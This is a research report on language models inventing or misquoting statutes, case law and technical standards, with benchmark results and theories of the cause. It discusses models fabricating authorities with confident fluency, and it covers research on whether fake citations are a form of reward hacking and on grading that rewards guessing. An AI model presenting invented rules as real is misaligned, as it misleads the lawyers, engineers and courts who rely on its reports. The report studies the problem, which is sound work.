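# AI Fabrication of Statutes, Codes and Technical Standards in Regulated Professional Work

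## What a citation to a rule contains and how it can be false

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can draft a court brief, a tax memorandum or an engineering specification in minutes, with citations to the rules that support it. Some of those citations are to a statute, regulation, court decision, building code or technical standard that does not exist. Others attribute invented wording to a real document. Lawyers, insolvency practitioners, tax advisers, engineers and government officials have put such citations into work for which they are personally responsible. The problem is easiest to count in the courts, where *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) identified more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations and found the number growing year over year.

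Such output is commonly called "hallucination". The English insolvency judge Mullen (2026), in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, applied the word where "AI generates false or misleading information, which it presents as fact". That definition covers far more than citations, and it assumes that a machine was at fault, which someone reading the finished document often cannot know. People made up citations before chatbots existed, though rarely, and Liu and colleagues point to a 2009 federal case in Puerto Rico. This report prefers the narrower term "fabricated authority", which means an authority that does not exist or a quotation that does not appear in the authority named. The term describes only the text and does not imply intent. If the authority is real but does not contain or govern the matter in question, the error is a misattribution.

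Ordinary slips belong in neither group. Gorenstein, a federal judge in New York whose ruling appears in *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate*, did not count a citation as "fabricated" if the case was real and supportive but the volume or page was wrong. Human drafters make such mistakes regularly. Liu and colleagues found more than ten in appellate briefs from 2012 to 2021, including "216 F.3d 659" instead of "276 F.3d 659".

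### Kinds of authority

An authority is any source that a professional cites as binding or persuasive. Legislatures pass statutes. Ministers or agencies make regulations under powers granted by a statute; for example, the Insolvency (England and Wales) Rules 2016 were made under the Insolvency Act 1986. Both statutes and regulations consist of numbered provisions, which may be called sections, rules or clauses.

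Lawyers cite court decisions differently, by the names of the parties and the decision's place in a published series. For example, "995 F.2d 348" means the decision starting on page 348 of volume 995 of the *Federal Reporter*, second series. Depending on the court, a decision may bind later judges or only persuade them.

Engineers and architects work largely from texts that private bodies write. A model code, such as the International Building Code, is a complete set of building rules that a private organisation drafts for governments to adopt. It binds only where a state or city has enacted it, often with local amendments. A technical standard is usually narrower, and might specify how to test a helmet or what properties a type of pipe insulation should have. Standards bodies such as ASTM International and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) publish thousands of them. Following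 a standard is voluntary unless a contract or a regulation requires it.

### How a private standard becomes law

A regulation can make a private standard compulsory by naming it, which is called "incorporation by reference". The US Congress let federal agencies do this to limit the volume of official print. According to the National Archives' guidance on the Federal Register, the law then treats the standard as if the government had published it in full, with "the force and effect of law".

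Incorporation by reference depends on exact citation. Under the Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2018), an agency must state the document's title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number, and tell readers that the document is a requirement. The incorporation covers only the approved edition, so a later revision by the standards body has no legal force under that regulation until the agency publishes a notice and amends the Code of Federal Regulations.

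The latest edition of a standard is not always the one the law refers to. For US construction sites, *Head protection*, a regulation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) at section 1926.100 of title 29 of the Code, requires employers to provide helmets that meet the 1997, 2003 or 2009 edition of ANSI Z89.1. It does not list a newer edition, ANSI's *American National Standard for Industrial Head Protection* (2014). Even a careful drafter can therefore misstate the rule by updating the citation to the newest edition. In March 2026 the American Society of Safety Professionals was still backing a petition for OSHA to move to more current versions (ASSP, 2026).

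### The parts of a citation

Based on that rule, a safety consultant might write, "Workers exposed to high-voltage shock need helmets that meet Section 9.7 ('Electrical Insulation') of ANSI Z89.1-2009." This sentence makes five claims, and each needs its own check.

| Part | In this sentence | What a check takes |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | ANSI Z89.1 | A search of the publisher's catalogue or an official registry |
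| Version | The 2009 edition | The regulation as it stood on the date of the work, to see which editions it lists |
| Pinpoint reference | Section 9.7 | A copy of that edition with its original numbering |
| Quoted words | "Electrical Insulation" | A word-for-word comparison with that copy |
| Proposition | Workers exposed to high voltage need helmets that meet the section | A reader who understands the section and the regulation around it |

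The last row differs in kind from the others because a memo can get the identifier, edition, section number and quotation right and still misstate the law. For example, a memo would be wrong to claim that the law forbids every helmet not built to a listed edition, because a further paragraph of OSHA's rule also accepts a helmet if the employer demonstrates that it is at least as effective as one that is.

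A citation to a court decision contains the parties' names and a reporter reference, and a mismatch between them can reveal that the citation is false. A citation to a rule often has only a number, with nothing to check it against. Someone who reads "Rule 12.37(5)" and knows that Rule 12.37 exists has little reason to doubt the citation.

### Errors in court filings

Liu and colleagues built a list of five error types out of problems in real court filings. All five concern citations to cases.

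A non-existent citation refers to something that does not exist. A plaintiff in Nevada, for example, cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which is not a real case. A citation with a mismatched name combines the name of one real case with the reference for another. A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a number from the Westlaw legal database that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a New York decision.

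A wrong pinpoint sends the reader to the right case but the wrong page. The court order that Liu and colleagues cite here is a slightly awkward fit, since the lawyer had given no page at all and the court warned that it would disregard citations without one. A misquotation puts words between quotation marks that are not in the decision, as when a litigant in Colorado attributed a sentence about courts policing themselves to the Supreme Court's *Chambers v. NASCO*. Misrepresented content means that the case is real but does not support the proposition. For example, a brief in Pennsylvania relied on *Blackwell v. Eskin* for what a defamation plaintiff has to show about the offending words, a point the opinion does not address.

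These types overlap in practice. *Mata v. Avianca* is the 2023 New York case that first brought the problem wide attention. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounts that the brief in that case cited a nonexistent decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with a genuine reporter reference that led to a different case. One document can also contain several types. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reproduces an Oregon ruling on a brief that contained at least 15 fabricated case citations and at least nine false quotations, some of them attributed to real cases, and that also misdescribed real decisions.

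### The same errors in statutes and standards

This list needs some adjustment for rules, because a rule has no parties to mismatch and its text can change while its number stays the same.

The simplest error is an invented provision. *AI Hallucination Cases*, legal scholar Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions involving AI hallucinations, records an example from Israel in May 2025. Prosecutors opposing the return of a seized phone relied on a statutory definition of an "institutional computer". The judge searched legal databases and the internet and found no such law.

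Invented text is harder to spot when it is attributed to a real provision. In the judgment by Mullen, a law firm's letter quoted Rule 12.37(5) of the insolvency rules as empowering the court to release an outgoing office-holder from liability. The real Rule 12.37(5) deals with who may apply to replace an administrator. Charlotin lists a similar Canadian case from July 2025, in which a man defended himself with a made-up version of section 92 of the statute governing the tribunal that heard him. The alteration can also be much smaller. Liu and colleagues made the misquotations for their tests by swapping one or two words for synonyms, which leaves the sense of a judge's sentence intact. Small changes can matter more in legislation, where replacing "shall" with "may" turns a duty into an option.

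With technical standards, a typical error is to cite a real standard's number for the wrong subject. The National Insulation Association (NIA), a US trade body, asked a chatbot to specify insulation for chilled-water pipes. NIA's *Bad Specs* reports that the draft called for a vapor retarder, the layer that keeps moisture out, "per ASTM C921". That standard exists, but it covers the properties of jacketing materials and sets no vapor retarder criteria for the foam in question. This is a misattribution, close to what Liu and colleagues call misrepresented content. Statutory rules can be misattributed too. The chatbot in Mullen's case cited Rule 12.39 as a source of power over the transfer of insolvency cases, but that rule is about inspecting court files.

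The remaining error, presenting a superseded version as current, has no counterpart among the five types. Riana Pfefferkorn, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, does list outdated law among the categories in Charlotin's database, alongside fabrication, false quotation and misrepresentation. In *Lewis v. Eagle County*, a Colorado case from November 2025, Charlotin counts one reliance on repealed law and four fabricated cases.

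The numbers of two editions of a standard can differ by a single character. ASTM International lists C991-25a, its *Standard Specification for Flexible Fibrous Glass Insulation for Metal Buildings* (2025), as "Active" and C991-25, without the final letter, as "Historical". NIA sensibly advises checking that the edition year is current and that the standard applies to the product. But if a regulation has incorporated the standard, a current edition year is not enough, as the hard-hat rule shows.

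### Which errors are hardest to detect

An invented number is the easiest of these errors to catch, since one search of a complete registry will reveal it. A real number attached to the wrong name or subject is the next easiest, because the document's title often reveals the mismatch. Invented text under a real number is harder to catch because someone has to open the provision and compare the words. That may take just a minute, but a reviewer who only confirms that the rule exists will miss the invented text.

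A citation to a superseded version is probably even harder to detect. Every word of the quotation may match a genuine official text, and the error appears only when someone compares the provision's history with the date that matters for the work. Misrepresented content is the hardest to detect, because looking up the provision doesn't settle what it supports, and competent readers can disagree about that.

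Wrong pinpoints have no fixed place in this order. A reader can check one quickly in a copy that has the official page numbers, but free copies of American decisions often lack them, and none of the software Liu and colleagues tested detected this type of error reliably. The problem is smaller in legislation because paragraph numbers are part of the text.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Colombia, offers some indirect support for the ranking. It grades short-answer questions by the legal competence they demand. Questions about whether a rule exists count as low complexity, while questions about its literal wording or its validity at a given time count as medium. The grades describe how hard it is to answer questions rather than to check citations, but the two tasks draw on much the same knowledge.

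### What a signature or seal means

A licensed professional is someone whose right to practise depends on a regulator and who answers personally for signed or sealed work. Lawyers in US federal courts have this duty under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who presents a paper to the court certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its legal contentions or that there is a serious argument for changing the law. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a July 2025 decision in Charlotin, the court found that two lawyers had broken the rule because their certification was not reasonable. Other courts have addressed citations explicitly. In a ruling covered by News From The States, Arizona's Court of Appeals saw promise in AI tools for people who cannot afford a lawyer, provided that whoever signs the brief checks that the cases "are real and accurately cited". UNC Law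 Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes a change to one state's court rules that requires filings to verify both points.

An engineer's seal serves a similar purpose on drawings and specifications. It generally attests that the engineer prepared the document or directly supervised its preparation, and it makes the engineer accountable, as a licence holder, for the contents. An engineer who seals a specification with the wrong ASTM number is responsible for that number, even if a chatbot supplied it.

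## How a language model produces a rule that does not exist

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. The software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text to make these predictions accurate. This stage, called pretraining, produces a "base model". Further stages, called post-training, turn the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and sometimes declines to answer.

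### From a rule number to invented wording

Suppose a user asks a chatbot with no documents or search tool which rule lets an English court release an outgoing insolvency office-holder from liability. The chatbot is likely to name the 2016 insolvency rules. After the word "Rule", the most likely continuation is a number, a full stop and another number, because every rule in that set follows this pattern. A paragraph number in brackets often comes next. The next words are a phrase such as "the court may", which appears in many provisions, and then words that fit the user's question. Each step is a reasonable prediction, but the process never compares the sentence with the official text.

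The form of a rule is easy to learn because it is regular. Someone who has read Rules 12.35 and 12.36 can predict that there is a Rule 12.37 and that it probably has numbered paragraphs, but not what paragraph (5) provides. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) distinguishes "systematic" facts, such as which of two numbers is larger, from "arbitrary" facts, which can't be worked out from a general principle. The link between a provision's number and its wording is mostly arbitrary, so a model has to memorise it. A model that hasn't can still write text in the right form, so polished drafting is poor evidence that a quotation is genuine.

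Kalai and Vempala point out that writing one token at a time makes no difference statistically, since any probability distribution over whole documents can also be expressed as a series of next-token predictions. In practice, though, a model that writes this way can produce an opening that has no true ending, such as "Rule 12.37(5) empowers the court to release". A base model is unlikely to continue with a retraction, because published text rarely contains one.

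### A lower bound on errors

Kalai and Vempala proved that, under certain conditions, a good base model must make errors on arbitrary facts at some minimum rate. The main condition is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability turn up about that often in real text. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration.

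*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at OpenAI, extends the earlier proof to cover questions and "I don't know" answers. It compares writing with a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can be used for this sorting by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The paper shows that the model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in sorting, less some correction terms. If nothing in the training text separates the true wording of a rule from false ones, the model will make many errors in sorting them and so must also make many in writing.

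For arbitrary facts, this leads to a lower bound on the error rate based on the "singleton rate", the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements that each pair a rule's number with what the rule provides. If 200 of them concern rules that come up only once, the singleton rate is 20%. A calibrated base model that never abstains should then get the wording wrong in roughly 20% of its answers or more, if users ask about each rule in proportion to how often the training text mentions it.

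The 200 rules mentioned once are used to estimate how many rules the model has never seen, and are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong. According to a statistical result that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of a sample made up of items that appear only once approximates the chance that the next item drawn will be new. When a question concerns a rule the model has never seen, the model can only guess at the wording, and almost any guess will be wrong because there are vastly more wrong wordings than right ones.

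The full bound holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. For rule wordings, E is so large that the second term is negligible. The third term matters more. With 1,000 examples it is about 2.4, so the bound guarantees nothing, and the example above illustrates the proportion, not a realistic corpus size. With a billion mentions in the same proportion, the term shrinks to half a percentage point and the bound for a calibrated model is about 19.5%.

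The proof also assumes that every training statement is true, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that the correct answers are random and independent of one another. Kalai and colleagues argue that errors in the training text and multiple ways of stating a fact would tend to raise the real error rate. But legislation does not fit the independence assumption, because a rule's heading, its neighbours and its parent statute all give clues to its content. A model might therefore make fewer errors than the bound implies about the gist of an unseen rule, though probably not about its exact words.

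Experimental support is partial. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran simulations with n-gram models, which are much simpler language models that predict each word from the few before it. As the share of facts appearing once in the training data went from 0% to 100%, the rate of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The slope is half what the singleton rate alone would give, but calibration also worsened, which the bound allows for. The simulations did not involve legal or technical identifiers.

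### What the bound does not cover

The bound applies to base models, while professionals use models that have been through post-training, so the 20% in the example does not predict how often a commercial chatbot will hallucinate. A developer can avoid this bound by teaching the model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme case of a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". Such a system never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a predictor of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

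The bound also explains little about famous provisions. A leading section of a statute appears in judgments, textbooks and commentary, so its singleton rate should be close to zero. Kalai and Vempala noticed the same difficulty with books and articles, which models invent even though authors and indexes mention real ones repeatedly. In a peer-reviewed successor to the 2025 paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that poor representation could be the cause, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. This separate explanation is plausible for statutes too, but the singleton argument doesn't establish it.

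Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, dispute how much calibration matters. They keep most of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions but replace calibration with a simpler property they call "innovation", the probability that a model produces statements absent from its training data. They show that innovation almost always leads to hallucination. More training data alone doesn't remove the problem, and neither does giving up calibration, unless the model also stops producing new statements. Their result depends on treating all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. That seems a fair approximation for exact quotations from legislation, since new wording attached to a real rule number is nearly always wrong.

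A stronger objection is that the fault lies in the technology itself. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) argues this from a proof by Xu and colleagues that no computable model can match every computable version of the truth. If so, better incentives would not be enough. But the proof concerns all possible questions, so it has limited bearing on whether a system can avoid inventing rules. The rules in force in one country form a finite list, which a database can hold in full, and a model can decline to answer when it has no match.

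### Recognising a name without knowing the rule

If a model is to abstain rather than invent a rule, it needs some internal signal of when to abstain. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for such a signal in two versions of Google's Gemma 2 and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as "unknown" if it got every fact wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler components, to find components that were active for only one of the two groups.

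The researchers found some components that responded to known entities and others that responded to unknown ones. One of the latter responded to unfamiliar names such as "Michael Joordan" and the film title "20 Angry Men". To test whether these components affected behaviour, the researchers changed their strength while asking the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" component made the model refuse almost every time. Strengthening the "known" component reduced refusals slightly, and in one example the model made up facts about a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were similar but weaker in the two larger models.

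In 2025, Anthropic traced a related mechanism in its Claude 3.5 Haiku model. According to a summary in *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the model refuses to answer by default, and "known entity" features suppress the refusal. Anthropic's researchers suggested that hallucinations often occur when this suppression misfires and the model recognises a name and answers without knowing the relevant fact. The post's own experiments on Gemma show that a model can recognise an entity and still get facts about it wrong. In Arabic, Gemma placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, although the recognition mechanism still worked.

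This could happen with legislation. "Insolvency Rules 2016" is a familiar name, and "Rule 12.37" may have appeared several times in a model's training data. If those words trigger the known-entity signal, the model could go on to write paragraph (5) without having memorised it. This is an inference, because neither study tested rule numbers.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) provides the closest test on legal material. It examined 4,587 citations that an open model with eight billion parameters wrote in answers about US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity as it wrote each citation, then tested the classifier on citations from other questions. It scored 0.886 at telling real citations from fabricated ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A classifier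 trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance.

So at least one small model contains some trace of the difference between real and fake citations, and the trace seems to be specific to citations. Naboulsi expressly rules out the reading that the model "knows" a citation is fake. The result covers court decisions, not statutes or technical standards.

### Why grading rewards a guess

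Post-training could teach models to act on such signals more often. Kalai and colleagues argue in both papers that the usual way of grading models works against this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the 2025 paper gave no credit for abstaining. Developers use these scores to choose between models, so they end up favouring models that guess, even if nobody intends it.

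In the 2026 paper, researchers had four leading models from late 2025 each answer 4,326 short factual questions twice and abstain when the two answers were inconsistent. Abstaining reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, because some of the discarded answers were right.

| Model | Accuracy without the safeguard | Accuracy with it | Score without it, if an error costs one point | Score with it, if an error costs one point |
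|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

A developer would reject the safeguard if accuracy were the only measure, but adopt it if errors counted against the model. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one gains one, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. A professional who signs a court filing is arguably in that position. Yet when the researchers announced penalties of three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had never answered.

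Like benchmarks, training on human preferences can create this pressure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Models used as judges can similarly mark fluent falsehoods as correct. A rater who doesn't look up a citation can't tell a fabricated rule from a real one, and may well reward the answer for appearing well sourced.

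Naboulsi's main experiment tested whether fabricated citations fit this account by putting 900 questions to twelve versions of open models, taken from different stages of training. In the post-trained versions, asking for citations raised the share of answers with a fabricated citation from 34% to 74%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised it only to about 45%, so length does not explain most of the effect. In base models, asking for citations lowered the share from 9% to under 1%. The contrast between post-trained and base models was nearly as large for case law as for the other subjects.

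These figures are weaker evidence against post-training than they look. Base models seldom produced any citation, so they had few chances to fabricate one, and a base model that Naboulsi added later responded to the request much as the post-trained models did. Most of the increase was already present after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. This weakens the reward explanation, because the stages that optimise for preferences or scores come later. Naboulsi concludes that the reward explanation is possible but unproven, and that plain instruction-following, in which a model asked for two authorities supplies two, could produce the same results.

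Lawyers and engineers routinely ask for the rule that supports a statement. Such requests are still a practical risk, because this kind of prompt increased fabrication in the experiment.

### Standards known mainly at second hand

Technical standards combine several of these problems. Standards bodies often sell their documents, so the full text may be missing from a model's training data, while the identifiers appear in regulations, catalogues, product sheets and project specifications. Incorporation by reference adds to the imbalance. The text of the US hard-hat rule, for example, gives a model the standard's number but little information about what any particular section of the standard requires.

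In the terms of the singleton argument, the number of such a standard appears often in training text, while the wording of a clause appears rarely or never. The known-entity research suggests that a familiar number could make the model less likely to refuse when it hasn't learned the clause. Second-hand descriptions can also be wrong or out of date, and Kalai and colleagues note that base models may reproduce errors in their training text. The insulation trade body found that a chatbot had cited ASTM C921 for vapor retarders, which is the kind of mistake one would expect from these causes. But a single example can't show which cause produced the mistake, and none of the experiments described above used technical standards.

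### When an invention returns as context

A model's next token depends on everything in the conversation so far, including its own earlier answers. Suppose it invents a power under Rule 12.37(5) and the user asks what an applicant must prove to obtain a release under it. The invented power is now part of the input, and the software marks who wrote each message but not whether it is true. An answer that elaborates on the power fits the conversation better than one that withdraws it. The same thing can happen in a new chat if the user pastes in a draft containing the power and asks for improvements.

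Kalai and Vempala illustrate the problem with an absurd prompt about the names of "The 15 Elves of San Salami". There may be no factual way to continue such a prompt, so the only sound response is to reject the premise. Training may discourage this, since *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), in a review of earlier research, notes that human raters prefer responses that agree with them. A user who asks a follow-up question about a rule has usually already accepted that it exists, so rejecting the premise means disagreeing with the user.

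There is little direct evidence of how language models invent rules. The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues lists "snowballing", in which early errors lead to later ones, among the causes that other researchers have proposed, but does not analyse it. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests how models respond to 2,260 concepts that do not exist. These are general concepts rather than provisions or standards, but the test resembles a user asking about an invented rule. In some cases, a model answered about a different concept without saying so, or altered the name slightly. With legislation, such a switch could produce a correct description of a neighbouring rule under the wrong number.

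The effect of context is a likely mechanism for fabricated authorities, but it still needs a proper test. It does give users a reason to distrust the common check of asking the chatbot in the same conversation whether the rule is real, because the reply depends partly on earlier text in which the chatbot treated the rule as real.

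## How often models invent or misquote rules when answering from memory

To measure how often chatbots invent or misquote rules, researchers usually ask a model legal questions without giving it documents or a search tool, then compare the rules it cites with the official record. Error rates range from zero to nearly 97%, largely because researchers differ in what they count as an error. Some counted only rules that do not exist, while others included real rules that do not support the claim, or looked for quoted words that are missing from the official text.

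### Whether the cited section exists

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) covers the most recent models and tests them on Thai law. It had 33 models decide 500 cases from three Thai courts, spread evenly across 17 areas of law, and cite the sections that applied. In the setting that tests memory, the models received only the facts, the questions and the date of the court's decision.

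The researchers then looked up each cited section in a database of 106,041 sections from 5,912 Thai laws. They counted a citation as invented if the database did not contain the law, or contained the law but no such section. They excluded citations that the database could not confirm or rule out, such as those to ministerial regulations it does not hold.

| Model answering from memory | Invented citations |
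|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 6,157 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 of 4,940 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 of 3,692 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 3 of 3,995 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 4 of 4,489 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.2% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal | 11.1% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 14.9% |
| OpenThaiGPT 8B | 23.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B-A3B | 44.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni 30B-A3B | 53.0% |

The best models have almost stopped inventing Thai statutes. They made no errors in 6,157 citations, which suggests a true error rate below about one in 2,000 on questions like these, if errors occur independently. This result is more impressive than it would be for a famous American statute such as the US Bankruptcy Code, which appears far more often online.

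Paying for a proprietary model does not guarantee this performance. GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal is a commercial model that the Chinese company Z.ai trained specifically for legal work, but more than one in ten of the sections it cited did not exist. Its legal training lowered this rate by less than four percentage points compared with the general model it was built on.

Across all 33 models, the researchers counted 19,815 invented citations. Of these, 16,209 named a law that does not exist, and 3,606 cited a nonexistent section of a real law. These totals mostly reflect weak models. Two small Nvidia models, Nemotron 3 Nano and its Omni variant, produced most of the invented laws. The totals also give extra weight to 15 of the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because those 15 answered each question three times while the other models answered once.

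A check that only confirms that a cited rule exists would have passed the English law firm's letter about Rule 12.37(5). It would also pass a citation to a real section that has nothing to do with the case.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues give some indication of the second problem by comparing each model's citations with the sections the court relied on. Their score, from 0 to 1, falls when a model misses sections the court used or cites others. Answering from memory, the large providers' proprietary models scored between 0.26 and 0.60. Only five of the open-weight models scored above 0.16.

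A low score does not prove misattribution, since a model may cite a relevant section that the court didn't need. Even with the court's own sections in the prompt, the proprietary models reached only 0.86 to 0.92, but the scores from memory were much lower. A model can cite only real sections and still miss much of the law that decided the case.

### Whether the rule supports the claim

The Colombian benchmark measured misattribution directly. Manrique and colleagues asked 15 models legal questions without giving them internet access. They told the models to base their answers on Colombian legal sources, and the short-answer form had a field for the law or article relied on. For 350 of the questions, GPT-5.4 classified each numbered rule the models cited as correct, real but not supporting the claim, or non-existent.

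Of 5,140 citations, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% were to the wrong rule and 1.6% were to a rule that does not exist. GPT-5.4 got 90.3% of its citations right, compared with 23.1% for Nvidia's Nemotron 49B. Amazon's Nova Lite cited nonexistent rules most often, in 5.8% of its citations, followed by Nemotron at 4.9%.

To check the language model used as the judge, a legal expert and two students reviewed a sample of answers without knowing which model had written each one or what the judge had decided. They agreed with the judge in 91% of cases on whether an answer contained a wrong or invented citation. In every disagreement, the judge had missed an error, so the true share of correct citations may be somewhat lower than 53.2%.

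But the human check treated wrong and invented citations as a single category, so it supports the overall error rate better than it supports the split between 45.2% and 1.6%. Some citations the judge called wrong could be to rules that don't exist.

Another concern is that GPT-5.4 was both the judge and the top scorer. The human reviewers found that it marked its own answers more harshly than those of other models, which is reassuring, but that comparison covered overall quality scores, not citations alone.

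Four of the benchmark's ten hardest written questions asked which article of a 2022 statute on conciliation, a form of dispute resolution, governed a particular matter. Models averaged about 0.1 out of 1 on each. They averaged 0.28 on questions about whether a rule exists, compared with 0.51 on questions about the difference between two legal concepts. The existence questions were among those that models answered worst from memory, though a person with access to a registry could answer many of them in a minute.

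Asking a second chatbot is a limited safeguard because agreement between models is not independent confirmation. On the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. These questions did not specifically test citations.

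### Whether the quoted words are real

Recalling a provision's exact wording is harder than recalling its number. In *GPBAM*, Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models the statute name and section number of 200 German provisions and asked for the exact text of each. Half were the provisions that appear most often in the sample solutions to a set of practice exams in public law, and half were those that German courts cite most.

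The researchers scored each answer's overlap with the official text from 0 to 100, based on the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, even if other words come between them.

| Model | Examination provisions | Provisions courts cite most |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74.9 | 69.8 |
| Mistral Large | 56.5 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 50.8 | 39.1 |
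| GPT-5 mini | 21.7 | 17.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 10.2 |

The median model scored about 21 on the first set and 17 on the second. A model could score 75 by reciting three quarters of the provisions perfectly and getting nothing right on the rest, or by getting every provision roughly three quarters right, so the score is not the percentage of quotations that were accurate. The prompt also let a model summarise if it could not give the exact wording, and an honest summary scores badly on this measure.

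Even so, the scores show that none of these models could reliably recite the provisions, which were among the best known in German law. The singleton argument in the previous section suggests that the models would do worse on an obscure regulation, because it appears less often in the training text.

In an older Chinese test, models made more errors as the citations they had to give became more exact. For *CLAW*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected all 306 of China's national statutes, with their earlier versions, and divided them into articles, paragraphs and subparagraphs. They tested ten models available by early 2025. In one task, a model received the text of a provision and the version of the law it came from, and had to say where in the law it appeared.

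When asked to locate a known text, the best model, ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro, named the right article 58.8% of the time. On average, the models named both the right article and the right paragraph only about a third as often as they named the right article. In a second task, which asked them to recite the text, the models also did worse on articles divided into paragraphs.

The Chinese results suggest that the bracketed number in a reference such as "Rule 12.37(5)" is the part most likely to be wrong, even though it makes the citation look more precise.

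The Chinese study also describes the errors of DeepSeek-R1, which it rates as the best performer overall. They vary a good deal in how easily a reader would notice them:

- In a paragraph of the Patent Law on confidentiality reviews, the model replaced a reference to "procedures, time limits" with "specific measures".
- It recited an article of the Criminal Procedure Law correctly, then added sentences adapted from a different article. One of them sent seized property to the court, where the real law sends it to the state treasury.
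- Asked for the 2017 text of a paragraph in the Civil Procedure Law, it supplied text from a much older version.
- Asked for an article on the rights of foreigners with permanent residence, it wrote a provision about people stranded by natural disasters or equipment failure. The researchers could not find that text in any version of the law.

The Criminal Procedure Law example is probably the most dangerous for a reviewer, because its first sentence matches the official text exactly and someone who checks that sentence may stop there.

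In evidence from Canada, *GRACE* (Xu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested two much weaker models, each with four billion parameters and small enough to run on a single graphics processor. They were Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and a copy of it that the researchers had trained further on questions about Canadian federal statutes. Both answered 195 questions, with and without the relevant statute, and software searched the statute for every passage the models had put in quotation marks.

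Without the statute in the prompt, the software could not trace 96.7% of the original model's 184 quotations or 83.2% of the retrained model's 273. With it, those shares fell to 21.1% and 19.5%. The software extracted everything between quotation marks, so some untraceable passages may not have been attempts to quote the law, but that is unlikely to explain most of such a large gap.

When the original model lacked the statute, it often gave incomplete or malformed answers, which at least alerted readers to a problem. After the extra training, it wrote fluent legal prose and quoted more often (1.4 times per answer instead of 0.9), but most of the quotations still had no source. The training examples had always included the statute, so the model seems to have learned to quote but not how to respond when the statute was missing.

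### Invented court decisions

Research on false citations began mainly with American case law. Dahl and colleagues reported in 2024 that the public models then available hallucinated more than half the time on a range of legal tasks, according to the summary by Manrique and colleagues. The models tested are now several generations old, so that work is mostly of historical interest.

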